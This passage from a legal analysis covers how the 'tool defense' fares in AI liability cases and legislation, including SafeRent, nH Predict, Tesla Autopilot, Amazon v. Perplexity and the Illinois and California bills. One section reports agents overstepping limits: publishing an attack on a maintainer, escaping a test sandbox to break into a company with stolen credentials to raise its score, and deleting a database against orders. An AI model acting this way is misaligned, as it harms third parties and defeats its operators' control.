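CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, later renamed SafeRent Solutions, did less well with another product, a score for each applicant that it sold to landlords. Mary Louis and Monica Douglas, Black renters with government housing vouchers, sued the company in Massachusetts in 2022. They alleged that the score counted credit history and debts unrelated to rent but ignored vouchers, which pay much of the rent whatever the tenant's finances. Louis received a score of 324 and a recommendation to decline her.

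*A Home for Digital Equity*, a law review article, describes both cases as examples of an old problem, in which landlords turn people away based on imperfect proxies that often track race. The cases differ in who chose the proxy. WinnResidential decided that a shoplifting charge mattered, whereas SafeRent allegedly decided how much an old credit card debt counted and gave the landlord only the resulting number.

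SafeRent argued that landlords made the decisions. In July 2023, six days after the trial ruling for CoreLogic, Judge Angel Kelley refused to dismiss the main housing discrimination claims. The parties settled, and the court approved the agreement in November 2024. SafeRent paid about $2.3 million without admitting fault and accepted five-year limits on scoring applicants with vouchers.

Nobody can know whether SafeRent would have lost at trial. CoreLogic had also failed to end the race and national-origin claims against it early. A judge sent them to trial in 2020, and CoreLogic won only after the court heard evidence about how landlords used CrimSAFE. SafeRent might have produced similar evidence that landlords set their own cut-offs or often ignored the score. But it would have had more trouble showing that the criteria behind the score were the landlords' own.

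### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

UnitedHealth's nH Predict compares a patient with records of millions of others and predicts how long the patient will need nursing home care after leaving hospital. In the suits over the program, the companies that built and used it belong to the same corporate group, so the defendants attribute the decision to clinicians.

In November 2023, the family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle, joined other patients in suing UnitedHealth in Minnesota. Lokken's family says that UnitedHealth stopped paying after 19 days of therapy and that the family then spent $12,000 to $14,000 a month on his care until he died. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth used the software nH Predict to override patients' doctors and disciplined or fired employees who departed from its predictions.

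The health news site STAT reported that month that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later within 1%. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Staff would have had almost no discretion if the target applied to each patient, but if it applied to an average across patients, they could have approved a long stay for one person as long as others left early.

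The plaintiffs also say that nH Predict is wrong 90% of the time, because patients win about nine in ten appeals. But by their own account, only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with no information about whether the other 9,980 denials were correct. Patients with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, so the error rate could be far below 90%. But because so few patients appeal, UnitedHealth cannot treat a lack of complaints as evidence that its staff checked the predictions.

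In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and of the related duty of good faith, because UnitedHealth had stated in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The tool defense is therefore unusually important in this case. UnitedHealth kept that promise if clinicians made the decisions, but it may have broken the contract if they merely approved the program's answers, even when those answers were medically sound.

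No court is publicly known to have determined how often staff could or did depart from nH Predict. UnitedHealth asked to split discovery into phases, which could have delayed the plaintiffs' access to evidence on this question, but the court denied the request. A Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that the insurer's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, but these figures do not separate the program's influence from that of stricter managers.

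### Criteria, rejection and review

The cases support a working test with three questions: who set the criteria, whether the software could reject a person without review, and whether any review was real. No court has adopted it in this form.

| Software | Who set the criteria? | Could it reject without review? | Was the review real? | Result for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrimSAFE | The landlord | The landlord decided what followed a result | Doubtful at first, through the landlord's own settings | Won after trial and on appeal |
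| SafeRent's score | SafeRent, allegedly | It recommended, and landlords decided | Never decided | Failed to dismiss the main claims, then settled |
| Workday's tools | Workday, allegedly | Disputed | Disputed | Partly failed to dismiss, no finding of liability |
| nH Predict | UnitedHealth's own group | UnitedHealth says clinicians decide | Disputed | Two contract claims continue |

A vendor's liability seems to depend most on who set the criteria. CoreLogic won even though the landlord's first check was poor, because the landlord set the rule. When a company designs the discriminatory choice into its system, as Facebook allegedly did with the advertising tools in *Liapes*, it has much more trouble blaming the customer.

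Machine learning makes this question harder. Mobley alleges that one Workday tool tracks which candidates an employer disfavors and then recommends fewer people like them. If that is true, the bias came from the employer's past decisions, and Workday designed the system that learned and repeated it, possibly without either company writing down a rule. A court could reasonably hold both companies responsible.

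Software can also reject people without an automatic "reject" function. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, the software ranks them, and a recruiter reads only the top 100 applications. Workday could truthfully say that a recruiter made the final decision, but the other 900 applicants would still have a good argument that the software rejected them.

If staff depart from a program's recommendations once in a thousand cases, the recommendations may be excellent or the staff may be approving them without checking them. A court would learn more from how long staff spent on each case, whether they could see the reasons for the recommendations, and what happened to employees who disagreed. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 denials, which is too little time to read a medical file. Under US rules for medical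 software, it also matters whether a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation.

If the review was a formality, the customer is usually the first to blame, because it employs the reviewers. The vendor is also responsible if it designed the product so that customers could not examine the reasons for its recommendations, or sold it as a way to avoid examining them. A vendor can strengthen its defense by letting customers set the criteria and explaining every score, as CoreLogic did in part with CrimSAFE. But employers pay for screening software largely because they do not want to read every application, and a vendor that promises to save them that work will find it harder to argue in court that they reviewed the applications themselves.

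## Does the defense hold when the system acts on its own?

The less a user directs a system, the weaker the developer's claim that the user caused the harm. The user or deployer usually stays responsible too, because US law treats software as the instrument of whoever uses it. This matters most for AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps, operate other software and often act without asking anyone first. In 2025 a Florida jury held Tesla liable for a third of the compensation for a crash involving its driver-assistance system, plus punitive damages. In August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that Perplexity's shopping agent was its users' tool, though only under anti-hacking statutes.

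### Software as its user's instrument

In agency law, an agent can make contracts that bind its principal, but only a person can fill that role. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the law that American courts often follow, excludes programs because they cannot hold rights or owe duties. The lawyer Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, quotes its rule that "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." If a program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected, the user is in the same legal position as the user of any other faulty instrument. (The alleged agent in *Mobley* was Workday, which is a company and therefore a legal person.)

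Contract law takes a similar approach. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under the act, two such programs can form a contract even if nobody on either side knew about it. If a restaurant's purchasing program orders 40 cases of cooking oil from a wholesaler's sales program overnight, the restaurant generally has to pay for them, even if its manager would have ordered only four.

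The statute's official commentary calls an electronic agent a tool and says that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results, because the tool has no will of its own. The drafters also expected that programs might one day learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and they left courts to adapt the definition if that happened.

This rule can be harder on users than the rules for human agents. Yao recounts a *New York Times* report from March 2026 about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

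Under American agency law, a human assistant with the same instructions would have had no authority to buy a sponsorship. The businessman could have held Heyneman to the deal only if Heyneman himself had made the assistant appear authorized. But if the program is just Heyneman's tool, its acceptance looks like his own. He might still get out of the contract if the businessman had reason to know the acceptance was a mistake.

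Both rules protect the other party to a transaction, who cannot know who wrote the software or what its user told it to do. They barely address the developer, whom the user can still sue over a defect after paying that party. A developer can therefore cite these rules to show that the user is responsible, but not that the user is solely responsible.

### Tesla's early wins

Juries have been hearing the defense in cases about driver assistance for longer than in cases about any other form of automation. Tesla's Autopilot can steer, brake and accelerate, but the company tells drivers, and has told regulators, that drivers must stay attentive and be ready to take over. When a car crashes, Tesla argues that the driver was responsible.

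That argument worked in Los Angeles in April 2023. Justine Hsu was using Autopilot on a city street when her Model S swerved into a curb, and the airbag injured her face. Tesla pointed out that it had warned drivers in the manual not to use Autopilot on city streets. The jury awarded her nothing, and jurors told Reuters that Tesla had warned drivers clearly and that a distracted driver was to blame.

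Tesla won again in Riverside County that October. Micah Lee had died when his Model 3 left a highway and hit a tree, and two passengers suffered serious injuries. Tesla said that Lee had been drinking and that it was unclear whether Autopilot was on. The jury found, nine to three, that the car had no manufacturing defect. That finding does not cover design defects.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22 and standing next to the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

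McGee admitted fault and settled with the victims before the trial. Tesla told the federal jury in Miami that he had also been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control, and that no car made in 2019 would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs answered that Tesla had designed Autopilot for highways but let people switch it on anywhere, that it monitored drivers' attention badly, and that Tesla's marketing encouraged drivers to trust it too much.

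On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla liable for a defective design and for inadequate warnings. It put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. The award worked out like this:

- $59 million for Benavides's parents and $70 million for Angulo made $129 million in compensation;
- Tesla's 33% of that was about $42.6 million;
- the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, for a total of about $242.6 million.

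The tool defense therefore saved Tesla about $86.4 million, McGee's share of the compensation, because in Florida a careless defendant generally pays only its own share. It did not reduce the punitive damages, which were nearly five times as large as Tesla's share of the compensation.

The two sides also disagreed about the limit on punitive damages they had set before the trial. Tesla read it as three times its own share of the compensation, which would have cut its total bill to about $170 million. The plaintiffs read it as three times the full $129 million in compensation, which would put the award well within the limit.

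Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026 to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had already said it would appeal. The punitive damages look like the easiest part of the verdict to challenge. In 2025, a Florida appeals court ruled that another family suing over a fatal Autopilot crash could not seek punitive damages, citing Tesla's warnings and its compliance with industry standards.

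*Benavides* does not show that juries have stopped accepting Tesla's argument, since the jury put two-thirds of the fault on the driver. The outcome may have differed from Hsu's partly because Benavides and Angulo were bystanders who had agreed to nothing, whereas Hsu was the driver and had Tesla's manual. The plaintiffs also had stronger evidence because their expert recovered crash data from the car's computer that Tesla had said it could not find.

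A robotaxi has no driver to blame, and its passenger has no more control than a passenger in an ordinary taxi. The company can still blame other people on the road. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise settled with her, so no jury had to decide which injuries the driver caused and which the robotaxi caused.

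### The shopping agent as a browser

*Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns an agent that did what its users wanted. The agent, which the courts call the Assistant, is part of Perplexity's web browser, Comet. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the Assistant shops on Amazon by taking screenshots of the user's browser and sending them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on where to go next. Only the browser, which runs on the user's computer, exchanges data with Amazon.

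Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorize such products in its store. Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking statute, and a similar California law. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization.

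Perplexity argued that the user was the one visiting Amazon. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and payment details at checkout without making Apple the shopper.

The trial judge, Maxine Chesney, sided with Amazon. She found on 9 March that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission even if the user had given it access to the account, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which a company had its users' permission to enter their Facebook accounts but broke the law by continuing after Facebook told it to stop. Her order barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's protected systems. Ticong's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that it also required the company to destroy the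 data it had obtained there. The appeals court suspended the order on 17 March, the day it was due to take effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit appeals court set the order aside. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the central passage: "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person". The court concluded that the user was accessing Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help. It reached the same result under the California statute.

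### Limits of the Perplexity ruling

Calling the Assistant a tool explains less of this decision than it seems to. Nobody had sued the Assistant, and saying that it is not a person doesn't settle whose tool it was, since both the user and Perplexity were giving it instructions. The court decided it was the user's because Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the court assumed that the company had accessed Facebook and focused on whether that access was authorized.

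The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges interpret an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favor. It worried that Amazon's reading could make people criminals for using an AI browser. The rule would not apply in an ordinary negligence case, such as one brought by a supplier over lost files or a pedestrian over a broken leg. The judges expressly declined to decide whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims.

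The appeals court also asked who "accesses" a computer and treated the user and Perplexity as alternatives, whereas the *Benavides* jury in the Tesla litigation could hold both the driver and Tesla responsible and divide the damages. A developer that wins under the CFAA because its customer was in control may therefore still owe a share of the damages if the same agent causes an injury.

The result could also depend on how a company builds its agent. Wu points out that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent works on its own virtual computer instead of the user's. The appeals court left open whether a company with more control over its agent might be the one gaining entry. Two agents could therefore buy the same batteries for the same customer, and only one developer might risk breaking an anti-hacking law.

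Wu would presume that the developer shares the user's right to enter a website unless the website's operator shows that the developer used a particular visit for its own purposes, such as collecting data for another product. A shopper could then use either kind of agent. But the operator cannot see what the user asked for, so it might need to sue to find out. Wu answers that the operator can examine the agent's requests on the website's servers and learn the rest in discovery. The proposal also offers little guidance on compensation, because an agent can do a great deal of damage while doing what its user asked.

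The blog internetcases compares the ruling with two copyright disputes over who "does" something with a machine. In *Netcom*, a court declined to treat an internet service as directly infringing when its computers automatically copied a user's post. In *Aereo*, the Supreme Court held a company responsible for streaming television, even though its customers chose the programs, because it had built the system for that purpose. The blog places Perplexity closer to *Netcom*. By the same reasoning, a developer that built an agent mainly to get past websites' defenses might have more trouble using the tool defense.

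If the user is the one who accesses Amazon's site, the user may also be the one who breaks its rules, so a developer that wins by calling its product the customer's tool may shift legal risk to its customers. Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, asks whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's customers. The court noted that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service. Wu found nothing in the record suggesting that Amazon had closed the account of anyone who used the Assistant, although its terms allow it to.

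Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless," according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court rejected Amazon's latest bid on 10 September. The case continues before the trial court. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that its own servers contradicted. This could matter because the August ruling depended on what the servers did and did not do. No later ruling was publicly known by early December.

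Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. An Amazon spokesperson compared such agents to food delivery apps, which should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. By that comparison, an agent is a separate business with its own obligations. Amazon's position is awkward because, as Wu notes, it runs an agent called "Buy for Me" that shops on other retailers' sites.

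### Agents that nobody was watching

In other recent incidents, agents did things no user had requested. Yao describes one from February 2026, in which a volunteer software maintainer rejected code that an AI agent had submitted. The agent then reportedly wrote and published a personal attack on him. Its operator had allowed it to find bugs, propose fixes, respond to comments and write a blog, and had not read the post before it appeared.

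If the maintainer sued for defamation, the operator could not easily use the tool defense, because the tool was its own and it had allowed the tool to publish without review. The developer could truthfully say that it had never heard of the maintainer. But the operator had not asked for an attack, so the developer could not blame a malicious instruction, as it could if a user had demanded a libel.

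Hilbert recounts an incident in which the people running an AI agent disabled its safety filters to test its full ability to carry out cyberattacks. The agent escaped from the test environment and used stolen credentials to break into an unrelated company, taking roughly 17,600 recorded actions over four and a half days to improve its test score. The people running the test had also set the agent's goal, so there was no outside customer to accuse of misuse.

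Developers also cannot easily claim that destructive mistakes are unforeseeable. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database even though the customer had told it to change nothing. Replit's chief executive apologized and announced new safeguards. A developer whose agent deletes files today would have to explain why it had not learned from such incidents.

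### Four proposals and a deleted folder

Legal scholars disagree about whether agents need new rules, and their proposals are easier to compare on a single case. Suppose a furniture company gives an agent access to its cloud storage and tells it to cut costs. The agent deletes a large folder that nobody has opened for a year. The folder contained a supplier's product drawings, which cost the supplier $200,000 to replace. The agent's log shows that it had read a label naming the supplier as the owner. The developer had included a setting that requires human approval for deletions but left it off by default, and the furniture company never turned it on.

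In California, AB 316 would stop both companies from simply blaming the agent, but it would not divide the bill between them.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that general legal rules about harm, contract and fraud can handle new technology, that legislators know too little about where a technology is heading, and that large companies tend to shape special rules to suit themselves. Under ordinary tort law, the supplier would say that the furniture company was careless to let an agent delete files without approval, and that the developer's default setting was a design defect. If a jury put 60% of the fault on the furniture company and 40% on the developer, the furniture company would owe $120,000 and the developer $80,000.

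That result seems sensible, but the supplier might wait years for it. The court would first have to decide whether the agent is a product and whether losing data counts as damage to property or only as financial loss, which negligence law often does not cover. Under Dickinson's approach, judges would settle such questions case by case, and companies would meanwhile have to set their defaults without knowing the answers.

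Yao sorts cases by how the agent's actions relate to the user's plan. The furniture company chose the goal and left the means to the agent, which Yao calls joint planning. Deleting old files was a plausible way to cut costs, but deleting a folder labeled as another company's without asking probably was not, so Yao would treat that step as autonomous drift. The developer would then owe the whole $200,000.

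This gives developers a strong reason to make agents ask first, but it is too generous to the furniture company, which gave the agent the power to delete and ignored the approval setting. Yao borrows from the rule of "frolic and detour," under which an employer is not liable when an employee abandons the job to pursue private business. The comparison fails on these facts because the agent had no private business and was still working to save the furniture company money.

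*Operational Agency* keeps the ordinary rules and proposes a method for gathering evidence. A court would look at three features of the agent's behavior and trace each one to the people behind it:

- its pursuit of a goal, as a substitute for intent;
- its ability to predict consequences, as a substitute for foresight;
- its safeguards, as a substitute for reasonable care.

Here the goal came from the furniture company. The label in the log is evidence that a better-designed agent could have avoided the mistake. Both companies contributed to the lack of an approval step, since one chose the default and the other accepted it. Under the method, a court would probably divide the damages much as it would under ordinary tort law. The method would help more if the agent had created a second agent to do the deleting, because the court would map the links between the agents and back to the two companies.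 It also carries the risk Goldman saw in *Bouck*, that a court will assume the company knew whatever the software processed.

The last proposal extends respondeat superior, the rule that makes employers liable for their staff, to AI agents. A human clerk who deleted a folder labeled with a supplier's name would have been careless, and the furniture company would owe the full $200,000. If the same rule applied to the agent, the supplier would not have to prove who chose which setting. Hilbert thinks agency law handles the deployer "cleanly" but finds it unclear how the rule would apply to the developer who trained the agent. Courts would also have to depart from the *Restatement*, which treats the agent as an instrument, not an employee.

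| Approach | What decides the case | Who pays the $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tort law (Dickinson) | Whether each company was careless and the default was defective | Furniture company $120,000, developer $80,000 |
| Type of interaction (Yao) | Whether the agent went beyond the task without asking | Developer |
| *Operational Agency* | The same as ordinary tort law, with the agent's behavior as evidence | Both, probably in similar shares |
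| Respondeat superior | Whether the deletion was part of the agent's job | Furniture company |

A combination would work better than any one of these. The supplier had no say in the choice of agent, so it should be able to collect everything from the furniture company, which chose to delegate the work and benefited from it. Customers can already recover from a company whose chatbot misinforms them, as in *Moffatt*, and this would extend the company's liability to what its agents do. The furniture company could then recover part of the money from the developer by proving that the agent was badly designed, and a jury could divide the fault between them, as one did between McGee and Tesla.

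The developer's share should depend heavily on the approval setting. If the furniture company had turned it on and a manager had approved the deletion after seeing the supplier's name, the developer would have a good tool defense. If the setting had been on and the agent had bypassed it, the developer would have almost no tool defense, because the furniture company had used the control the developer gave it.

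## What liability limits have AI companies asked lawmakers for?

AI companies and their investors have usually asked lawmakers to regulate how people use AI but not how it is developed, which applies the tool defense to lobbying. In 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would have made developers immune from suits over some disasters. The White House asked Congress to stop states from penalizing developers for what other people do with their models. Neither proposal has become law.

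### California's SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm," such as mass deaths from a chemical weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. The attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules. The bill would not have given victims a new right to sue, but its written duty of care would have helped them with ordinary negligence claims.

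The computer scientist Andrew Ng objected that the bill regulated a technology instead of its applications. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and argued that if motor makers were liable for every harmful use, they would stop making useful motors. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, warned that liability for other people's misuse would halt development. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University wrote that no developer could predict every use of its model. OpenAI also opposed the bill, but mainly because it thought Congress should set the rules.

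Wiener replied that the largest developers had already promised to test for these dangers, and that people could already sue a careless developer under existing law. Another weakness in Ng's comparison is that regulating uses works on a blender company, which wants to obey the law, but probably wouldn't deter a terrorist who asks a model for help with nerve gas, since that is already a serious crime. The developer may be the only law-abiding party able to prevent that use.

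Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, took a position between the two sides. It asked legislators to remove most of the enforcement that could take place before any harm occurred, and to rely on holding developers liable afterwards. The quality of a developer's safety plan would count as evidence of whether it had been careful. Wiener accepted some of Anthropic's requests, and in August the company said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

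Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments," a point close to Ng's argument. A year later Newsom signed Wiener's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents but sets no general duty of care.

A law that regulates how AI is used still has to make someone responsible, often the developer's customer. In Illinois in May 2026, a property group opposed a bill against software that helps landlords coordinate rents because the bill put liability on landlords instead of on the software (Schweikert, 2026, *Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate artificial intelligence*).

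### The White House framework

By 2025 the industry was mainly asking Washington for preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws. That July, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a long moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, President Trump signed an executive order against state rules he considered excessive.

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of recommendations to Congress published on 20 March, says in its last item that no state should be able to "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models." It also warns Congress against "open-ended liability" in rules to protect children. The technology industry praised the framework, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026).

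The law firm Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* distinguishes the proposal from Section 230, which covers only information that someone else provided. The White House clause depends on who broke the law. Under that clause, it would not matter that ChatGPT composed its replies to the accused Florida State University gunman, because he, not OpenAI, allegedly committed the murders.

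The word "penalize" clearly covers fines, but it may or may not cover compensation that a jury awards to a widow. The law firm Alston & Bird also finds the clause's reach unclear. The framework preserves states' power to enforce "laws of general applicability" against developers, and those laws include negligence and product liability. A court could therefore read the framework as allowing the widow's suit or as barring it.

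In *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (2026), Tran, an analyst at the Institute for Security and Technology, asks where a duty to design a product well ends and liability for what its users do begins. Suppose a state requires chatbots to refuse requests for nerve gas recipes, and a developer leaves out the safeguard. If the state fines the developer before anybody has used the recipe, it is plainly punishing the developer's own failure. If a user then kills someone with the gas and the victim's family sues, they need to prove both the missing safeguard and the death. That suit is about both the killer's conduct, as the developer will say, and the design, as the family will say.

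Tran expects that such a federal law would not override a narrow rule, such as California's requirement that companion chatbots have a protocol for users in crisis. A broader duty to keep monitoring users and adapting the safeguards would be easier to attack as liability for what users do, so state legislators might avoid writing one. Tran is less convincing in saying that the judge in *Garcia* cleanly resolved the case as a design defect, because the judge only let the claim proceed.

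The clause would help developers most where a criminal used the model. It would probably not affect *Raine*, because Adam Raine was harmed as a user and broke no criminal law by killing himself. It also would not help the developer of an agent that deleted a supplier's files without being told to, since no third party acted unlawfully.

In those cases, victims could lose nearly everything they might claim from the developer. Negligence and product liability are mostly state law, so barring states from applying them leaves nothing in their place unless Congress creates a federal claim, which the framework does not propose.

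Congress has not enacted the clause. Republican leaders promised to seek Democratic support for a national framework, but the best-known House draft, discussed below, took a different approach to preemption. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January, and lists company liability among their priorities. The clause is unlikely to pass in the new Congress without large concessions.

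### The immunity in Illinois's SB 3444

In February 2026, Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*. The bill would have protected developers of "frontier" models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million worth of computing.

The immunity applied only to "critical harm," which had two parts. A frontier model had to cause or materially enable at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. It also had to do so in one of two ways:

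- through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- through conduct with "no meaningful human intervention" that would be a crime if a person did it.

Under the bill's text, developing such a weapon was a critical harm only if the casualties or damage also reached the threshold, though Quartz (2026) described it as a critical harm by itself.

A developer would have been immune if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model, and had published a transparency report at release. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of matters such as testing and cybersecurity, and the developer could redact trade secrets. A developer that already had a similar protocol could qualify instead by accepting certain European Union safety requirements or by giving a federal agency access to its models for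 evaluation. A developer did not have to publish either document for a new model if it foresaw no material difference from one it had already evaluated.

No one had to judge whether the protocol was adequate. A developer could have published a weak protocol, followed it, and still been immune after a disaster that better testing would have prevented. Recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, which is more than ordinary carelessness.

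The kind of critical harm involving weapons covers a person who misuses a model, as in the tool defense. The other kind corresponds to the opposite argument because it covers a system that acts alone, and it would have given developers something close to the autonomy defense that California's AB 316 bars.

### What a victim could claim

Suppose a man uses a frontier model to make a poison gas and releases it in a railway station. The victims' losses average $2 million each, and the attacker has no money. A jury finds that the developer tested its model carelessly but not recklessly, and assigns the developer 20% of the fault. For simplicity, assume the developer pays only its own share.

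| Event | Killed or seriously injured | Immune under SB 3444? | Developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas attack | 60 | No, too few victims | $24 million |
| Gas attack | 140 | Yes, if it had met the publication conditions | Nothing |
| Shooting planned with the same model | 140 | No, because a gun is not a listed weapon and a person acted | $56 million |

The developer would pay each victim of the smaller gas attack $400,000. It would owe nothing for the larger attack, although it had been just as careless and had contributed to more than twice as many injuries.

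The 140 victims could still sue the attacker, or a company that had built the model into its own product, since the bill protected only the developer. They could also sue the developer if they proved that it had been reckless, had not published its protocol, or had not followed the protocol before release. They would have an incentive to show that fewer than 100 people were seriously hurt, while the developer would want the count to be higher.

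If the immunity were meant to keep developers solvent, a cap on total damages would do that without leaving victims of the worst attacks with nothing. The bill also did not require developers to carry insurance or pay into a compensation fund.

### OpenAI's position and Anthropic's bill

OpenAI testified for SB 3444 in April. A company spokesperson said the approach reduces the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." Law professor Gabriel Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible," and Anat Lior, also a law professor, said it set a very low standard.

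OpenAI reversed course in May, when its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor," according to *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. She said that OpenAI had supported the bill because it helped align state and national safety standards, and that the company had said nothing about the safe harbor.

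That explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill, which made the protocol and the report conditions for immunity. A developer that published neither would have lost the immunity but broken no rule. Without the immunity, the bill would have contained almost nothing for OpenAI to support. Transformer also reports that the sponsor had called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI."

Anthropic backed SB 3261, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. The bill would have required large developers and chatbot companies to publish and follow safety plans and report serious incidents, and the largest developers to get yearly outside audits. It would also have barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable catastrophic risk." The attorney general could have sought penalties for violations of the act, but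 the bill created no new claim for the family of a child harmed by a model. Munis overstates the bill's reach in writing that it would make developers liable when a model harms a child.

| | SB 3444 | SB 3261 |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect | Immunity for developers that publish two documents | Mandatory plans, reports and audits |
| Victims' ordinary claims | Barred above the threshold, without recklessness | Unchanged |
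| Penalties | None set out | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers, $50,000 for chatbot companies |
| Outside audit | Optional | Every year for large developers |

Under SB 3261's approach, the 140 victims of the gas attack could therefore have sued the developer as before. They might also have used the audit reports to show what the developer knew.

The Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May and has taken no action on it since, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page. Senators moved most of SB 3261 into SB 315, and a separate bill dealt with chatbots and self-harm. OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, and the House passed it unanimously. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026).

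The new law takes effect in January 2027, and audits begin in 2028. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so even the higher penalty is less than 0.6% of a year's revenue. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the act creates no private right of action, so victims cannot sue under it. They can still bring ordinary tort claims, which in the gas attack example would cost a careless developer far more than the penalty.

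A third bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (SB 3502, 2026), would have helped plaintiffs more directly. Introduced by Senator Rachel Ventura, it set out product liability claims against AI developers for bad design and poor warnings. A deployer could have been liable as a developer if it substantially changed the product, or if it caused the harm by deliberately misusing the product contrary to the developer's express warranty.

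### Proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed both to limit suits against developers and to make them easier.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Effect on liability |
|---|---|---|
| RISE Act, June 2025 | Senator Cynthia Lummis, Republican | Immunity when professionals use AI to serve clients |
| AI LEAD Act, September 2025 | Senators Dick Durbin, Democrat, and Josh Hawley, Republican | Federal product liability claims |
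| Great American AI Act, draft, June 2026 | Representatives Jay Obernolte, Republican, and Lori Trahan, Democrat | No state laws aimed at model development for three years |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | A group of Senate negotiators | Federal duty of care, with state AI laws overridden |
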